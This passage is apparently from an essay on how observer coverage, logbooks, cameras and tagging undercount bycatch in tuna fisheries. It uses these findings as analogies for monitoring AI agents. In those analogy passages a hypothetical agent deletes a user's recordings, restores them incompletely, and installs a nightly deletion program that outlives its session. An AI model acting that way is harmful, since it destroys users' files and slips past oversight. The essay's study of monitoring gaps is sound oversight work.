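The number of events that observers see will be about ck on average, with a variance of kc(1 − c). To estimate the total, scientists divide the number seen by c, which turns the variance into k(1 − c)/c. Taking the square root and dividing by k gives the typical error as a share of the true total:

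relative error ≈ √((1 − c)/(ck))

If ten events occur in a year, observers at 38 per cent coverage have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one, but the estimate of the total has a relative error of about 40 per cent. Observers will see about four events on average. If they see two, the estimate is about 5, and if they see six, it is about 16. Both results could easily occur, and a manager who got the first one year and the second the next would think that the harm had tripled when it had not changed. At 80 per cent coverage, the relative error falls to about 16 per cent.

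The table gives the chance of seeing at least one event, followed by the relative error.

| Events in the year | 5% coverage | 38% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5%, error 436% | 38%, error 128% | 80%, error 50% |
| 10 | 40%, error 138% | 99%, error 40% | over 99%, error 16% |
| 100 | 99%, error 44% | over 99%, error 13% | over 99%, error 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99%, error 14% | over 99%, error 4% | over 99%, error 2% |

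These formulas apply to any rare event that someone watches for at random, including a folder that an AI agent deletes in one session out of thousands. They also show that no single level of coverage is right for every harm. For a relative error e, the coverage has to be

c = 1/(1 + ke²)

Keeping the error to 25 per cent requires watching 62 per cent of trips when there are ten events a year, but less than 2 per cent when there are a thousand. The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so a bigger fleet with the same number of events needs the same share of its trips watched, and therefore more observers.

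In the simulation, monitoring the bigeye thresher required more than 80 per cent coverage, not 62. One likely reason is that the selected vessels encountered the shark fewer than ten times a year. With three events, the formula gives 84 per cent. Another likely reason is that sharks do not turn up independently of one another.

### Why clusters make it worse

Silky sharks often arrive in groups around a floating object, so one set may catch many of them, and an observer sees the whole group or none of it. If ten sharks are caught in two groups of five instead of one at a time, there are only two events to see. At 38 per cent coverage, the chance of seeing any sharks then falls from 99 to 62 per cent, and the relative error rises from 40 to 90 per cent. When animals come in groups of m, both formulas work with k/m in place of k.

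Watching whole trips has a similar effect. A vessel that stays in one area may catch the same species in set after set, and an observer on another vessel sees none of that catch. The dolphin "disaster sets" of the 1980s caused the same problem.

*Precision in bycatch estimates* (Amandè, Chassot and colleagues, 2012) measured how observer coverage affects the precision of bycatch estimates for European purse seiners in the Indian Ocean, where observers sailed on 4.6 per cent of trips from 2003 to 2009. The study treated the 115 observed trips as the entire fishery, drew 10,000 random samples from them at each level of coverage, and compared the estimates with the known totals. At the actual coverage, no species had a relative error below 50 per cent, and the estimates for turtles and for some sharks and billfish were too poor to rely on. Silky sharks were hard to estimate because they can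 be abundant in a single set, and oceanic whitetips because they occur singly or in twos and threes.

Observers in that programme cost 200 euros a day, and the average trip lasted 35 days. At that price, watching 38 per cent of the fleet's trips would have cost roughly 950,000 euros a year, and watching 80 per cent about 2 million. This isn't much money for a fishery that landed around 250,000 tons of tuna a year, though finding a bunk and a trained observer for each trip may be harder than paying for them.

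An older calculation by Lawson (1997), in *Estimation of Bycatch and Discards in Central and Western Pacific Tuna Fisheries*, starts from the variation between sets. The number of sets to watch is

n = (standard deviation ÷ mean)² ÷ (target error)²

On the small eastern Pacific vessels, where the standard deviation averaged 11.3 times the mean, a target error of 25 per cent would require observing about 2,000 sets, and a target of 10 per cent nearly 13,000. The formula assumes an unlimited number of sets, so it overstates the number needed when observers cover a large share of the fleet. For some species in the western Pacific, Lawson's formula required more sets than the fleets made in a year. He concluded that only a full count might give a reliable figure for those species.

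### When the usual answer is too low

Low coverage also tends to make a rare harm look smaller than it is. With ten events a year and observers on 5 per cent of trips, the observers see no events in 60 per cent of years, and the estimate is zero. In the other years they see at least one, and the estimate is 20 or more. The average over many years is correct.

Correa, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *How Observation Coverage Shapes Bycatch Metrics*, found this pattern in a simulation of Spanish purse seiners in the Atlantic. They fitted a statistical model to observers' records from 2015 to 2023, used it to generate bycatch for every set in the captains' logbooks, and sampled trips at different levels of coverage. The usual method multiplies the bycatch per ton of tuna by the fleet's tuna catch. In sets on floating objects, it typically underestimated bycatch of most species when coverage was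 below 30 per cent. Above 40 per cent it did well for common species. In sets on free-swimming schools, it underestimated bycatch when coverage was below 50 per cent. At low coverage the typical estimate for thresher sharks was 100 per cent too low, probably because the sampled trips caught none.

Ovando and colleagues found no such bias under random sampling. Both results can be true, because Ovando's team averaged the errors over many runs, while Correa's team took the median. For a regulator who gets one estimate a year, the median is the better guide to what to expect.

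Correa and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, which uses the location and season of each set to predict the bycatch in unobserved sets. It removed most of the bias at low coverage, but the researchers had generated the bycatch with the same kind of model, an advantage the method would not have at sea. The method also can't make up for having too few observations. For rare species in sets on floating objects, it usually failed unless observers covered more than half the trips, and for some species in free-school sets it failed even then.

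### When all the observers sail under one flag

All these calculations assume that observers sail on randomly chosen trips. On the small vessels of the eastern Pacific they do not, so Ovando and colleagues reran their simulation with observers only on Ecuadorian vessels. The typical error across species hardly changed, but the error for some species stayed at 50 per cent or more even when observers covered nearly every Ecuadorian trip. With 95 per cent of those trips observed, the estimate was more than 10 per cent too low for silky sharks and 75 per cent too low for bigeye threshers. The estimate for smooth hammerheads was reasonably accurate.

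The bigeye thresher estimate is the mean catch per observed set times the number of sets, so an estimate 75 per cent too low means that the Ecuadorian vessels caught about a quarter as many threshers per set as the fleet as a whole. This bias does not depend on the share of Ecuadorian trips that carry an observer, so observing more of them would make the estimate more precise but leave it about 75 per cent too low.

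An invented example shows how much the placement of observers can matter. A fleet makes 1,000 sets and catches 40 threshers. Ecuadorian vessels make 600 of the sets and catch 6 threshers, while the other vessels make 400 sets and catch 34. If observers watch all 600 Ecuadorian sets, they count 6 threshers, or one per hundred sets. They apply that rate to the 400 unobserved sets, add 4 threshers, and report a total of 10, which is 75 per cent too low. If they instead watch 200 sets, a third as many, chosen at random from the whole fleet, the relative error is about 32 per cent.

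The tuna check would not reveal this problem if the Ecuadorian vessels caught tuna at about the same rate as the others. *Report for Project 78* (Rice, 2018), a review of western Pacific shark data, recommends the same kind of check, comparing things that scientists can measure on both groups of vessels. The check is worth doing because a failure would show that the observed trips are unusual, but a pass is weak evidence about a species that nobody recorded on the unobserved trips.

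Ovando and colleagues think the actual programme is closer to the Ecuador-only simulation than to the random one. It may be worse, because the simulated observers chose at random among Ecuadorian trips and watched every set, while in reality part of the coverage is voluntary and the smallest vessels get none. The team points out that if those vessels catch most of a species, the current programme would miss most of the harm. They recommend spreading observers over the whole area and season, by random selection where possible. Where it isn't, IATTC could watch trips at fixed intervals or set a quota for each size of vessel. The team also asks managers to decide how large an error they will accept for each species, since the necessary coverage depends on that choice.

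### What the crew wrote and what the observer wrote

The small vessels' logbooks contain so few records of bycatch that nobody can measure how much they leave out. Rice's examination of SPC records from the western Pacific provides a better comparison. Crews mentioned sharks in 3.7 per cent of purse-seine logbook records, while observers recorded sharks in 31 per cent of the sets they watched from 2011 to 2015.

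The true gap may be smaller than those figures. The logbook records go back to years when the forms had no place for some shark species, and the observed sets were not spread evenly over the fishing grounds. Rice tried to compare the two records set by set but could not, because crews did not have to log the starting time in the form that observers used. He recommended matching the rules for both records, which would be an easy way to check the logbook on every observed trip. Some sets may also be missing from the logbooks. For the fleets of Papua New Guinea and the Philippines, observers recorded more sets than appeared in the logbooks, perhaps because vessels had not submitted all their logbooks or had left out sets that caught nothing.

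The omissions became clearer after the region's fishery commission banned crews from keeping oceanic whitetip sharks from January 2013 and silky sharks from July 2014. Both species then disappeared from the purse-seine logbooks, although observers kept recording them. In 2013, Rice's ratio of silky sharks to tuna was 0.35 in the logbooks and 0.47 in the observers' data. In 2014 it was zero in the logbooks and 0.41 in the observers' data. Crews were still logging mako, thresher and whale sharks that year. The logbook data for 2015 contain no sharks of any species, so they may be incomplete.

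This is probably because the logbook data contained no discards of these sharks. Once crews had to throw silky sharks back, the sharks no longer appeared in the logbooks. Anyone who relied on the logbooks would have concluded that the ban had ended the catch.

Logbooks can also be wrong about fish that crews keep. Hampton and Williams (2011), in *Misreporting of Purse Seine Catches of Skipjack and Yellowfin-Bigeye on Logsheets*, compared captains' logsheets with observers' records for western Pacific sets from 2005 to 2010, matching individual sets where they could. The logsheets showed no bias in total catch weight, but they did in the mix of species, especially for sets on floating objects. In those sets, captains recorded 86.2 per cent of the catch as skipjack, while observers estimated 74.6 per cent by eye. Captains reported at least 90 per cent skipjack in about 63 per cent of the sets,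 while observers did so in about 23 per cent.

Yellowfin and bigeye made up 13.8 per cent of the catch in the captains' figures and 25.4 per cent in the observers', so the logbooks recorded only a little over half of what observers saw of these two species. The captains may have been honest, since small bigeye and yellowfin are hard to tell apart and a captain in a hurry may write down the main species. The size of the error also varied between fleets. On Solomon Islands vessels the two records agreed quite well, and on Spanish ones observers reported nearly pure skipjack more often than the captains did. A logbook can evidently be right about the total catch and badly wrong about the minor species in it, even when the crew has no harm to hide.

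An observer's record is also less useful as a check if the observer gets the numbers from the captain, and exact agreement with the logbook can be a sign of this. Lawson tried to match 545 sets from the 1990s by their starting times, and only 20 had exactly the same time in both records. The tuna catch was also identical in 12 of those and differed by less than 10 per cent in the other 8. He inferred that the observers had taken both the times and the catches from the captain or crew. Among 106 further sets whose starting times were within an hour, about half had similar catches and a third had widely different ones. In 13 sets the observer recorded a tuna catch and the logbook showed none.

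Observers also differed in how many species they recorded, with averages ranging from 1.4 to 7.4 per set around floating objects. Many observers had made only a few trips, so some of that range is due to chance.

### Evidence from longliners

Longline vessels, which use hooks instead of nets, show the same pattern. Morrell and colleagues found a likely shortfall of 1.4 to 5.4 times in the American Atlantic, but the gap in Palau was much larger. *Precision of Data from Alternative Fisheries Monitoring Sources* (Gilman, Schneiter and Heberer, 2018) compared logbooks with camera recordings from four vessels there. Reviewers ashore watched the recordings of 69 sets, and the researchers had logbook entries for 67 sets by vessels with cameras but could not match the sets one by one.

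Catch rates from the cameras were about ten times those in the logbooks. The cameras showed 10.8 sharks and rays per 1,000 hooks, about 150 times the logbook figure of 0.07. The reviewers also counted 45 sea turtles, while the logbooks listed none.

These factors may exaggerate the problem even for longliners. The logbooks also understated tuna, the crews' target, by a factor of nearly 12. No logbook entry showed more than one animal of any species in a set, which the researchers attributed to misreporting. Some crews, or whoever entered the data, seem to have recorded only that a species was caught, not how many. Even so, the same logbooks understated sharks and rays by a factor about 13 times larger than the one for tuna, which a shared counting error would not obviously explain.

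The cameras did not make the crews keep better logbooks. Catch rates in the 67 entries from vessels with cameras were not significantly different from those in 6,574 entries from vessels without them. The sample was small, but crews had little reason to change, because nobody routinely compared their entries with the recordings. Gilman and colleagues contrast this with an Australian longline fishery where logbooks did improve. Officials there check randomly chosen entries against the video and fine crews for misreporting.

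## Silky sharks: deaths that observers undercount or cannot see

Scientists usually treat the observer's count as correct when they check a logbook. Several research teams have tested that assumption on silky sharks, which make up about 90 per cent of the sharks that tuna purse seiners catch. Silky sharks gather around FADs, and most of those caught are juveniles. The species takes about ten years to mature, and a female bears only six to twelve pups every two years, so the population recovers slowly.

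### One observer, two decks

For *Quantifying the accuracy of shark bycatch estimations in tuna purse seine fisheries* (2021), Forget, Muir and colleagues placed scientists on commercial seiners to make a reference count of sharks. The scientists counted from the upper deck, and also from the lower deck if the vessel had a chute there for releasing bycatch. Over four trips they counted 589 sharks in 74 sets. On three of the trips, an ordinary observer counted the same sharks independently. The fourth vessel had cameras instead of an onboard observer, and an experienced observer counted the sharks from the recordings.

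| Trip | Sets with sharks | Scientists' count | Other count made by | Average share of a set's sharks found | Sets undercounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific, 2012 | 16 | 205 | observer | 60% | 81% |
| Western Pacific, 2013 | 22 | 67 | observer | about 90% | 50% |
| Atlantic, 2016 | 15 | 77 | observer | 61% | 73% |
| Indian Ocean, 2018 | 21 | 240 | cameras | 35% | 100% |

The shares are averages over sets, so a set with two sharks counts as much as a set with thirty. The share of all sharks that observers missed may be higher, because they undercounted every set with more than ten sharks. The average for the 2013 trip also understates the observer's errors, because overcounts partly cancelled out undercounts. In half the sets the observer missed 46 per cent of the sharks on average, but in a few others the observer recorded twice as many as the scientists did.

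Much of the shortfall probably arises because an observer can watch only one deck at a time and has to ask the crew about the other. Crews sort and release sharks on both decks, and often nobody sees a shark until it is on the lower deck's conveyor belt. The Pacific observers' main job was to sample tuna, while the Atlantic observer's was to count bycatch, yet the Atlantic count fell about as far short as the 2012 count. Three trips are too few to be sure, but they suggest that telling observers to concentrate on sharks would not be enough to fix the undercount.

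The way a crew loads the catch also matters. *Silky shark post-release survival evaluation in tropical tuna purse seiners* (Murua, Ferarios and colleagues, 2024) covers two trips on vessels with hoppers, where only 14 per cent of the sharks slipped through to the lower deck on one trip and 4 per cent on the other. But *Comparing and contrasting EM derived purse seine fishery data* (Itano, Heberer and Owens, 2019) reports that few seiners in the western Pacific still use hoppers. Crews there also load faster than they used to, because tuna spoils quickly in water of 29°C or more. Observers sometimes cannot even take the five tuna they are supposed to measure from each scoop.

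Putting observers on more trips does not correct an undercount. Suppose a fleet brings 1,000 sharks aboard in a year, and observers record 60 per cent of the sharks on the trips they join. If they sail on a fifth of the trips, they record about 120 sharks, and scientists multiply by five to get 600. If they sail on every trip, they record 600. Full coverage removes the sampling error, but the total is still 400 too low. *Updated purse seine bycatch estimates in the WCPO*, which covers the western and central Pacific, therefore defines its totals as what observers would have recorded at full coverage, and says the shark totals are probably too low.

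Scientists could divide the count by 0.6, but that correction would not suit every set, because the undercount was worse in sets with many sharks. If sharks became more common around FADs, observers' counts would probably rise by less than the real catch.

### Cameras and observers on the same trips

Cameras can cover both decks at once, and they keep recording while the observer eats or sleeps. They did badly on the one trip that Forget and colleagues tested, but the reviewer had footage from only two cameras, one on each deck. The reviewer also could not identify about 30 per cent of the sharks to species or genus.

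Murua, Herrera and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Electronic Monitoring and human observer collected fishery data*, tested a fuller system on two seiners in the Pacific. It had three cameras above the working deck and three above the conveyor belt. Reviewers ashore and an observer aboard each recorded the bycatch from the same 155 sets on seven trips in 2017.

| Group | Cameras | Observer |
|---|---|---|
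| Sharks | 1,630 | 1,436 |
| Rays | 5 | 5 |
| Billfish | 30 | 43 |
| Large bony fish | 4,094 | 5,131 |
| Small bony fish | 227 | 6,770 |
| Turtles | 1 | 0 |

The two shark totals differ by 14 per cent, but the observer recorded thirty times as many small fish as the reviewers. Nobody had positioned the cameras to show small fish, which lie hidden among the tuna on the belt. The reviewers also could not identify the species of about 80 per cent of the sharks, while the observer identified all but one. The observer recorded six oceanic whitetips, a much rarer species, and the reviewers recorded none, though some may be among their unidentified sharks. A manager would learn little about a rare species from a good total for all sharks.

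A second observer was aboard on six of the seven trips because the vessels fished in the waters of two tuna commissions. Another version of the same paper gives all three shark counts for those six trips: 1,140 from the cameras, 1,212 from the first observer and 737 from the second. Both observers were trained and were aboard for the same trips, yet the second counted 39 per cent fewer sharks than the first. The cameras counted more sharks than the first observer over all seven trips only because of the remaining trip. Subtracting the six-trip totals from the seven-trip totals gives 490 sharks from the cameras on that trip and 224 from the observer.

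Murua, Herrera and colleagues conclude that the cameras' shark count was probably more accurate than the observer's, since the observer could not watch both decks. They may be right, but the trial had no reference count, so it cannot show how many sharks both methods missed. If an observer misses 40 per cent of the sharks and the cameras agree with the observer, the cameras have missed about 40 per cent too. One co-author also worked for the company that reviewed the recordings. Forget and colleagues recommend testing cameras against two observers, one on each deck. Two observers on every trip would cost a lot, so they suggest regularly running this test on some trips and using the results to correct the counts from the rest.

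The trial did find that cameras were clearly better than the observer as a check on the captain's catch figures. The observer recorded that the crew kept 10,034 tons of tuna and the logbook's total was 10,031, so the observer had evidently used the captain's figures, as Lawson suspected of observers in the 1990s. The reviewers' total was less accurate, at 9,476 tons, about 6 per cent below what the canneries bought. But the reviewers had made their own estimate, although they relied on the vessel's operator for the size of the scoop and the wells.

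Itano and colleagues compared eight cameras, an observer and two biologists on one trip with 37 sets. The observer recorded the most bycatch species. Itano's team recommends using cameras alongside observers, who can better see how the crew handles an animal and what condition it is in when it goes back into the sea.

### Sharks that die after release

A silky shark has to keep swimming to breathe. Once the crew has crowded the catch into a pocket of net beside the vessel, the shark can hardly move, and it may stay there while they scoop load after load of fish aboard. An observer can record that the crew released the shark alive, but not whether it was still alive a week later.

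Researchers detect deaths that observers cannot see by fitting sharks with satellite tags that record depth. A dead shark sinks, and at about 1,700 metres the tag detaches, floats to the surface and transmits its data. The tag also detaches if its depth stays constant for several days. Each tag costs 2,000 to 4,000 dollars, so most studies use only a few dozen.

On three French trips in the Indian Ocean, scientists tagged 31 silky sharks that showed signs of life. *Mortality rate of silky sharks* (Poisson, Filmalter and colleagues, 2014) reports that 72 per cent of the sharks brought aboard in the scoop were already dead, and that 48 per cent of those released alive died afterwards. So for every 100 sharks in the scoop, an observer might record 28 live releases, but only about 15 sharks would survive. Of the eleven tagged sharks from the scoop that died, seven died immediately and four died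 between 2.5 and 35 days later, after the vessel had left.

In *Global comparison of post release survival of silky sharks* (2015), Filmalter, Hutchinson and colleagues compared these results with two Pacific studies. The table also includes later trips on which crews used better handling and release methods. Survival is the estimated share of silky sharks that lived, out of all those caught, including those that were dead when they reached the deck.

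| Ocean and year | Silky sharks caught | Tagged | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, 2011–12 | 221 | 31 | 19% |
| Western Pacific, 2012 | 295 | 28 | 16% |
| Eastern Pacific, 2011–12 | 53 | 13 | 9% |
| Indian, 2020 | 278 | 28 | 43% |
| Eastern Pacific, 2022 | 303 | 16 | 59% |
| Eastern Pacific, 2023 | 312 | 8 | 34% |
| Pacific, 2025–26 | 702 | 22 | 37% or 51% |

The 2020 trip shows how researchers get from a few tags to an estimate for every shark. Onandia, Grande and colleagues (2021), in *New assessment on accidentally captured silky shark post-release survival*, graded the condition of all 278 sharks and tagged 28 of them. Twenty of the tagged sharks, or 71 per cent, lived for at least 15 days. All eight tagged sharks in good or excellent condition survived, as did nine of the thirteen that were tired and sluggish and three of the six in poor condition. The only one in very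 poor condition died. The team then applied these rates to the whole catch, which included 47 sharks in the best two grades, 61 in each of the next two, and 109 that were dead or dying:

survivors ≈ 47 × 1 + 61 × 9/13 + 61 × 3/6 + 109 × 0 ≈ 120

Of the 278 sharks, 109 were already dead or dying, and about 49 of the other 169 died later, so about 43 per cent survived. This estimate is rough because the rate for sharks in poor condition is based on six animals, but a second estimate, from blood samples, was 44 per cent. The fishing company funded the study. Its crew followed a code of good practice and had a conveyor belt for releasing bycatch from the lower deck, so survival may well be lower on an ordinary vessel.

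Tagged sharks alone can make survival look too high. In the newest study, *Post-Release Survival of Sharks Captured in the Western and Central Pacific* (Murua, Grande and colleagues, 2026), 20 of 22 tagged silky sharks survived for at least ten days. But the team tagged only sharks fit enough to carry a tag, and more than half of those it graded were in poor or very poor condition. When the team adjusted for this, using earlier results for the weaker sharks, its survival estimate fell from 91 to 51 per cent.

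They also estimated survival from lactate, which builds up in the blood during exertion, and got 37 per cent. Some sharks that looked fit enough to survive may therefore have been too exhausted to do so. The team warns that some lactate readings may be unreliable, so the true figure could be nearer 51 per cent. Ten days is also a short test of survival, since some sharks in the French study died weeks after release.

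A shark's survival depends only partly on how the crew treats it on deck. In the western Pacific study of 2012, every shark survived if the crew released it before crowding the catch together. Survival was 17 per cent for sharks in the first scoop and 7 per cent for those in later ones. On the two trips that Murua, Ferarios and colleagues studied, crews used the same kind of hopper and release ramp, and most sharks were back in the water within two minutes. An observer who recorded only these quick releases would have missed a difference in estimated survival, which was 59 per cent on one trip and 34 per cent on the other. On the trip with lower survival, the crew took 26 minutes on average to crowd the catch together, compared with 18 on the other, and far more sharks reached the deck dead or dying.

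These results also suggest that the western Pacific's ban on keeping silky sharks could not save most of those caught. At the survival rate measured there two years before the ban took effect, about five in six of the sharks that crews threw back would have died anyway.

Observers can help correct this error by grading each shark's condition, so that scientists can apply survival rates from tagged sharks to the observers' records. Observers can also do some of the tagging. In July 2023, IATTC staff went to Manta, Ecuador, to train observers to tag sharks and take blood samples, as part of a project to estimate how many sharks survive after release from smaller seiners.

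### Sharks caught under drifting FADs

Many silky sharks died without entering a purse seine. Crews used to build FADs from bamboo and old netting, and let some of the netting hang below the raft. Young sharks that gathered there swam into the mesh and died. The raft might drift for months between visits, and the carcass usually fell out within a day or two, so an observer aboard a seiner had little chance of seeing it.

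Marine biologists used two methods to find out how common this was in the western Indian Ocean, and published the results in 2013. They had satellite tags on 43 silky sharks, some of which they had tagged to study survival after release. After they excluded the sharks that died immediately, 29 remained. Four of these got caught under a FAD, after 4, 17, 75 and 94 days. The tags showed that each of the four abruptly stopped its usual movement up and down, stayed at a constant depth near the surface for between eight hours and just over two days, and then sank to the bottom.

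Many tags came off early, so the team could not simply divide four by 29 to get the risk over a fixed period. They fitted a curve to the number of sharks still under observation each day, and found that tracking ended at a rate of 0.024 per day, whether because the shark got caught or because the tag came off. Multiplying by the share that got caught gives the daily risk:

0.024 × 4/29 ≈ 0.0033

At that daily risk, a shark would survive about 300 days on average before a FAD caught it, and 71 per cent of exposed sharks would die within a year.

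For the second method, divers looked under 51 FADs with netting. They found no trapped shark under 33 of them, one under 14 and two under 4. To turn this snapshot into a daily rate, the biologists needed to know how long a carcass stays in the net. The four satellite tags, and a fifth tag that transmitted by sound, gave an average of 1.2 days, or a rate of loss of 0.85 per day. If sharks get caught at random at a constant rate, the proportion of empty FADs gives that rate:

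sharks caught per FAD per day = −0.85 × ln(33/51) ≈ 0.37

The published figure is 0.35, with a standard error of 0.08. The biologists then estimated that between 3,750 and 7,500 FADs were adrift in the Indian Ocean on any day:

0.35 × 365 × 3,750 ≈ 480,000 sharks a year

0.35 × 365 × 7,500 ≈ 960,000 sharks a year

Purse seiners in the same ocean had a known bycatch of about 82,000 silky sharks a year, so FADs appeared to kill roughly six to twelve times as many sharks as crews brought aboard. If the bycatch figure came from observers who missed 40 per cent of the sharks, the real bycatch was about 137,000, and FADs would still have killed 3.5 to 7 times as many.

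The total is much less certain than the standard error suggests. It assumes that the 51 FADs were typical of thousands, and the estimate of how long a carcass stays in the net is based on five sharks. The number of FADs is also a guess, based on one fleet's reports and assumptions about the others. An earlier estimate, from interviews with skippers, was 2,500 FADs, which would give about 320,000 deaths a year. The tag data and the divers' method both indicate a high risk, but only the divers' method gives a total, so the tag data do not confirm the figure of 480,000 to 960,000. If every young silky shark faced the risk that the tag data indicate, fewer than 3 per cent would escape the FADs for three years. Crews still met young silky sharks regularly, so the biologists thought that some of the population might live where there were few FADs, or that the decline was not yet visible.

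Sending observers to inspect the netting whenever a vessel visited a FAD would not have helped much. At the published rate, about ten sharks would die under a FAD in a month, but the divers found an average of only 0.4 per FAD. An observer who looked once a month would therefore see about one death in twenty-five.

The biologists argued that fixing the FADs was more urgent than counting the deaths more precisely, and suggested replacing the netting with materials such as sisal rope. Tuna commissions have since required non-entangling FADs. Murua, Grande and colleagues describe adoption of these FADs as widespread, and partly credit workshops where scientists and skippers worked on the designs together. Since a FAD lasts perhaps six months to a year, most of the old ones should have disappeared soon after crews stopped building them. The estimate of 480,000 to 960,000 deaths therefore should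 not be used for today's fishery. But we can't work out how many sharks still die under FADs from the adoption of a safer design alone; that would take another survey by divers, or more tags.

### What full coverage would miss

The three errors add up. Suppose again that a fleet brings 1,000 silky sharks aboard in a year and that its observers, one on every trip, record 600 of them. At the death rates from the French trips, their records would show 432 dead sharks and 168 live releases. A second observer on the other deck might find the missing 400, which would raise the counts to 720 dead and 280 released alive. Satellite tags would show that about 134 of those 280 died later, so about 854 of the 1,000 sharks would have died, nearly twice what the observers recorded. With the old FADs, another 3,500 to 7,000 sharks would have died under the rafts, and only divers or tags could have revealed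 them. These figures combine rates from different oceans and years, so they illustrate the size of the errors and do not describe any real fleet.

Someone who monitored every session of an AI agent could make similar mistakes. In the earlier example of Tom's deleted recordings, a monitor reading thousands of commands might overlook the deletion, as an observer overlooks a shark on the lower deck. To measure that error, a second person can read some of the same sessions without seeing the first person's notes.

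Suppose instead that the monitor notices the deletion, the agent restores the folder from a backup, and the monitor records the harm as repaired. If half the recordings are corrupt, Tom will discover it only when he tries to play them, weeks after the session log ended. To find out, the monitor would have to ask Tom later, just as researchers have to tag a released shark to learn whether it survived.

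The agent might also leave a small program that deletes old folders every night. The program would keep running after the session ends, much as a FAD keeps catching sharks after the vessel has gone. The log would record the command that installed the program, but not the folders it deleted the following month. To discover those deletions, someone would have to inspect the shared drive or hear from the people whose files had disappeared.

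## Crews and observers under pressure

Observers undercount silky sharks mostly because one person can't watch two decks. Dolphin records can also be unreliable because a captain whose vessel is close to its dolphin limit has a strong interest in what the observer writes. The crew may take more care when an observer is aboard (the observer effect), so observed trips no longer represent the others. Observers may also report fewer deaths than they saw, perhaps because the captain has threatened or bribed them.

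Putting an observer on every trip addresses the observer effect, since crews then take the extra care every time, but the count will still miss any deaths that observers leave out of their reports.

### Two kinds of observer on one fleet

One way to measure how an observer changes a crew's behavior is to watch the crew in secret. A crew member on one seiner did this, and the rate of dolphin deaths differed greatly from the rates on trips when the same captain and vessel carried a government observer. But Wahlen and Smith, in *Observer Effect on Incidental Dolphin Mortality in the Eastern Tropical Pacific* (1985), found that some captains' observed trips differed from one another by just as much, so the secret trip was weak evidence of an observer effect.

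Researchers compared two groups of observers, one of which captains had more reason to fear. Until March 1981, the National Marine Fisheries Service could use its observers' data to prosecute American captains who broke the rules on releasing dolphins. A court order then stopped this. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission's observers sailed on the same American fleet, but nobody used their data for prosecutions in either period. Observers were assigned to vessels almost at random. If captains behaved the same whoever was watching, both groups should have recorded about the same share of dolphin sets in which no dolphins died.

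| Observer | Sets with no deaths, 1979 to March 1981 | Sets with no deaths, April 1981 to 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| NMFS | 71.0% of 3,080 | 57.9% of 1,575 |
| IATTC | 65.4% of 2,392 | 61.6% of 2,073 |

The NMFS share fell by 13 percentage points once captains no longer risked prosecution, while the IATTC share fell by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant after allowing for area and season. So about 9 points of the NMFS decline can't be explained by a change in the fishery that affected both groups. Before the court order, the NMFS share was higher in all five combinations of area and season with enough data, and the difference was statistically significant in four of them.

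Sets that killed one to nine dolphins became more common, and sets with no deaths became rarer. Wahlen and Smith suggest that crews had spent more time freeing the last few dolphins when the observer's notes could be used against the captain. They did not test for a difference in sets with many deaths, which are rare and usually follow a problem such as a mechanical failure.

The test shows that an observer effect existed, but not how large it was. Even IATTC's data could lead to a halt in fishing if the American fleet reached its annual limit, so captains had some reason to be careful with either observer aboard. A crew with no observer may have killed slightly more dolphins or many more. Wahlen and Smith could conclude only that the official estimates of dolphin deaths were too low.

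One result did not fit their explanation. After the court order, the two kinds of observer should have recorded similar shares of sets with no deaths, but in one area between January and March the share was 56 per cent for NMFS and 71 per cent for IATTC. The gap may have been due to chance, or the two groups may have differed in some way that nobody had considered.

The test also relies on what observers wrote, so it can't distinguish between crews taking more care and observers falsifying records. A captain who feared prosecution had more reason to press the observer to leave out a death or two, which would produce the same figures. Extra care seems the more likely explanation.

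A company could run a similar experiment with AI agents by randomly assigning each session either to monitors whose findings can lead to penalties or to monitors whose findings are used only for statistics. A difference in recorded harm would show that the possibility of penalties affects the record, but the experiment would not measure harm in sessions that nobody monitors.

### Screening observers for missing deaths

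Individual vessel limits made each dolphin death matter more to the captain, and the average limit fell from 183 dolphins a year in 1993 to about 50 from 1999. Lennert-Cody and Berk (2005), in *Statistical Learning Procedures for Monitoring Regulatory Compliance*, looked for observers who might have given in to pressure from captains. They used records of 52,402 dolphin sets from 1993 to 2002, made by 209 IATTC observers on 1,976 trips.

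The method first predicts which sets were likely to have killed dolphins, using conditions that observers record and that affect the risk, such as the number and species of dolphins in the net, the length of backdown, and whether the net formed canopies. Lennert-Cody and Berk gave 36 such variables to a random forest, a program that builds thousands of decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their predictions. They trained it on two-thirds of the sets and searched the rest for suspicious reports.

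The forest missed 44 per cent of the sets with reported deaths and predicted deaths in 11 per cent of the sets without any. A single report that disagrees with the forest therefore means little, so the two statisticians looked for observers with many of them. They flagged the sets where the observer had reported no deaths but the forest most strongly predicted them, about 5.5 per cent of the total. They then calculated how likely each observer's number of flagged sets would be if every observer's sets had the same 5.5 per cent chance of being flagged.

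For example, an observer with 100 sets should have five or six flagged, and has about a 1 per cent chance of having twelve or more. But if all 209 observers had 100 sets each, about two would reach twelve by chance, so a high number is a reason to investigate an observer, though far from proof.

Lennert-Cody and Berk could partly check the method against a small group of observers whom IATTC already knew to be a problem. Some had confessed to misreporting, and other observers or fishermen had supplied evidence against the rest. This group tended to have a larger share of flagged sets than observers in general, as expected if the method works. However, no observer's share was far from everyone else's, which could mean that many observers misreported a little or that few misreported at all.

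The method would also miss an observer who recorded two deaths when there were six, because it checks only whether the observer reported any deaths. An observer could avoid suspicion by recording a shorter backdown than the real one or leaving out a canopy. And an honest observer who often sailed with very skilful captains might look suspicious, because the method measured a captain's skill only by whether he made at least 30 dolphin sets a year.

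The forest also learned from the reports it was meant to check. If misreporting had been common, the forest would have treated it as normal. Lennert-Cody and Berk thought misreporting affected at most a few per cent of dolphin sets, partly because IATTC checks the data three times. Staff go through each set with the observer after the trip, computer programs look for inconsistent numbers, and different staff then review the data without the observer.

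Misreporting in even a few per cent of sets could matter now that recorded deaths are so low. Crews make about 10,000 dolphin sets a year. If observers hid two deaths in each of 200 sets, the true total would be 400 higher than the recorded one. That is nearly half of the 859 deaths recorded in 2024.

### Reports of interference in the western Pacific

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) has required large purse seiners in the region's tropical waters to carry observers on all trips since 2010, apart from a break during the pandemic. It also audits the national and regional programmes that supply the observers.

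On each trip the observer fills in a form with yes-or-no questions about the vessel's conduct, including whether anyone aboard assaulted, obstructed or intimidated the observer, or asked them not to report an event. A "yes" can lead to a case, which the vessel's flag state investigates. The table shows the outcomes of cases from 2015 onwards for purse seiners and longliners together, from WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Regional Observer Programme* (2026).

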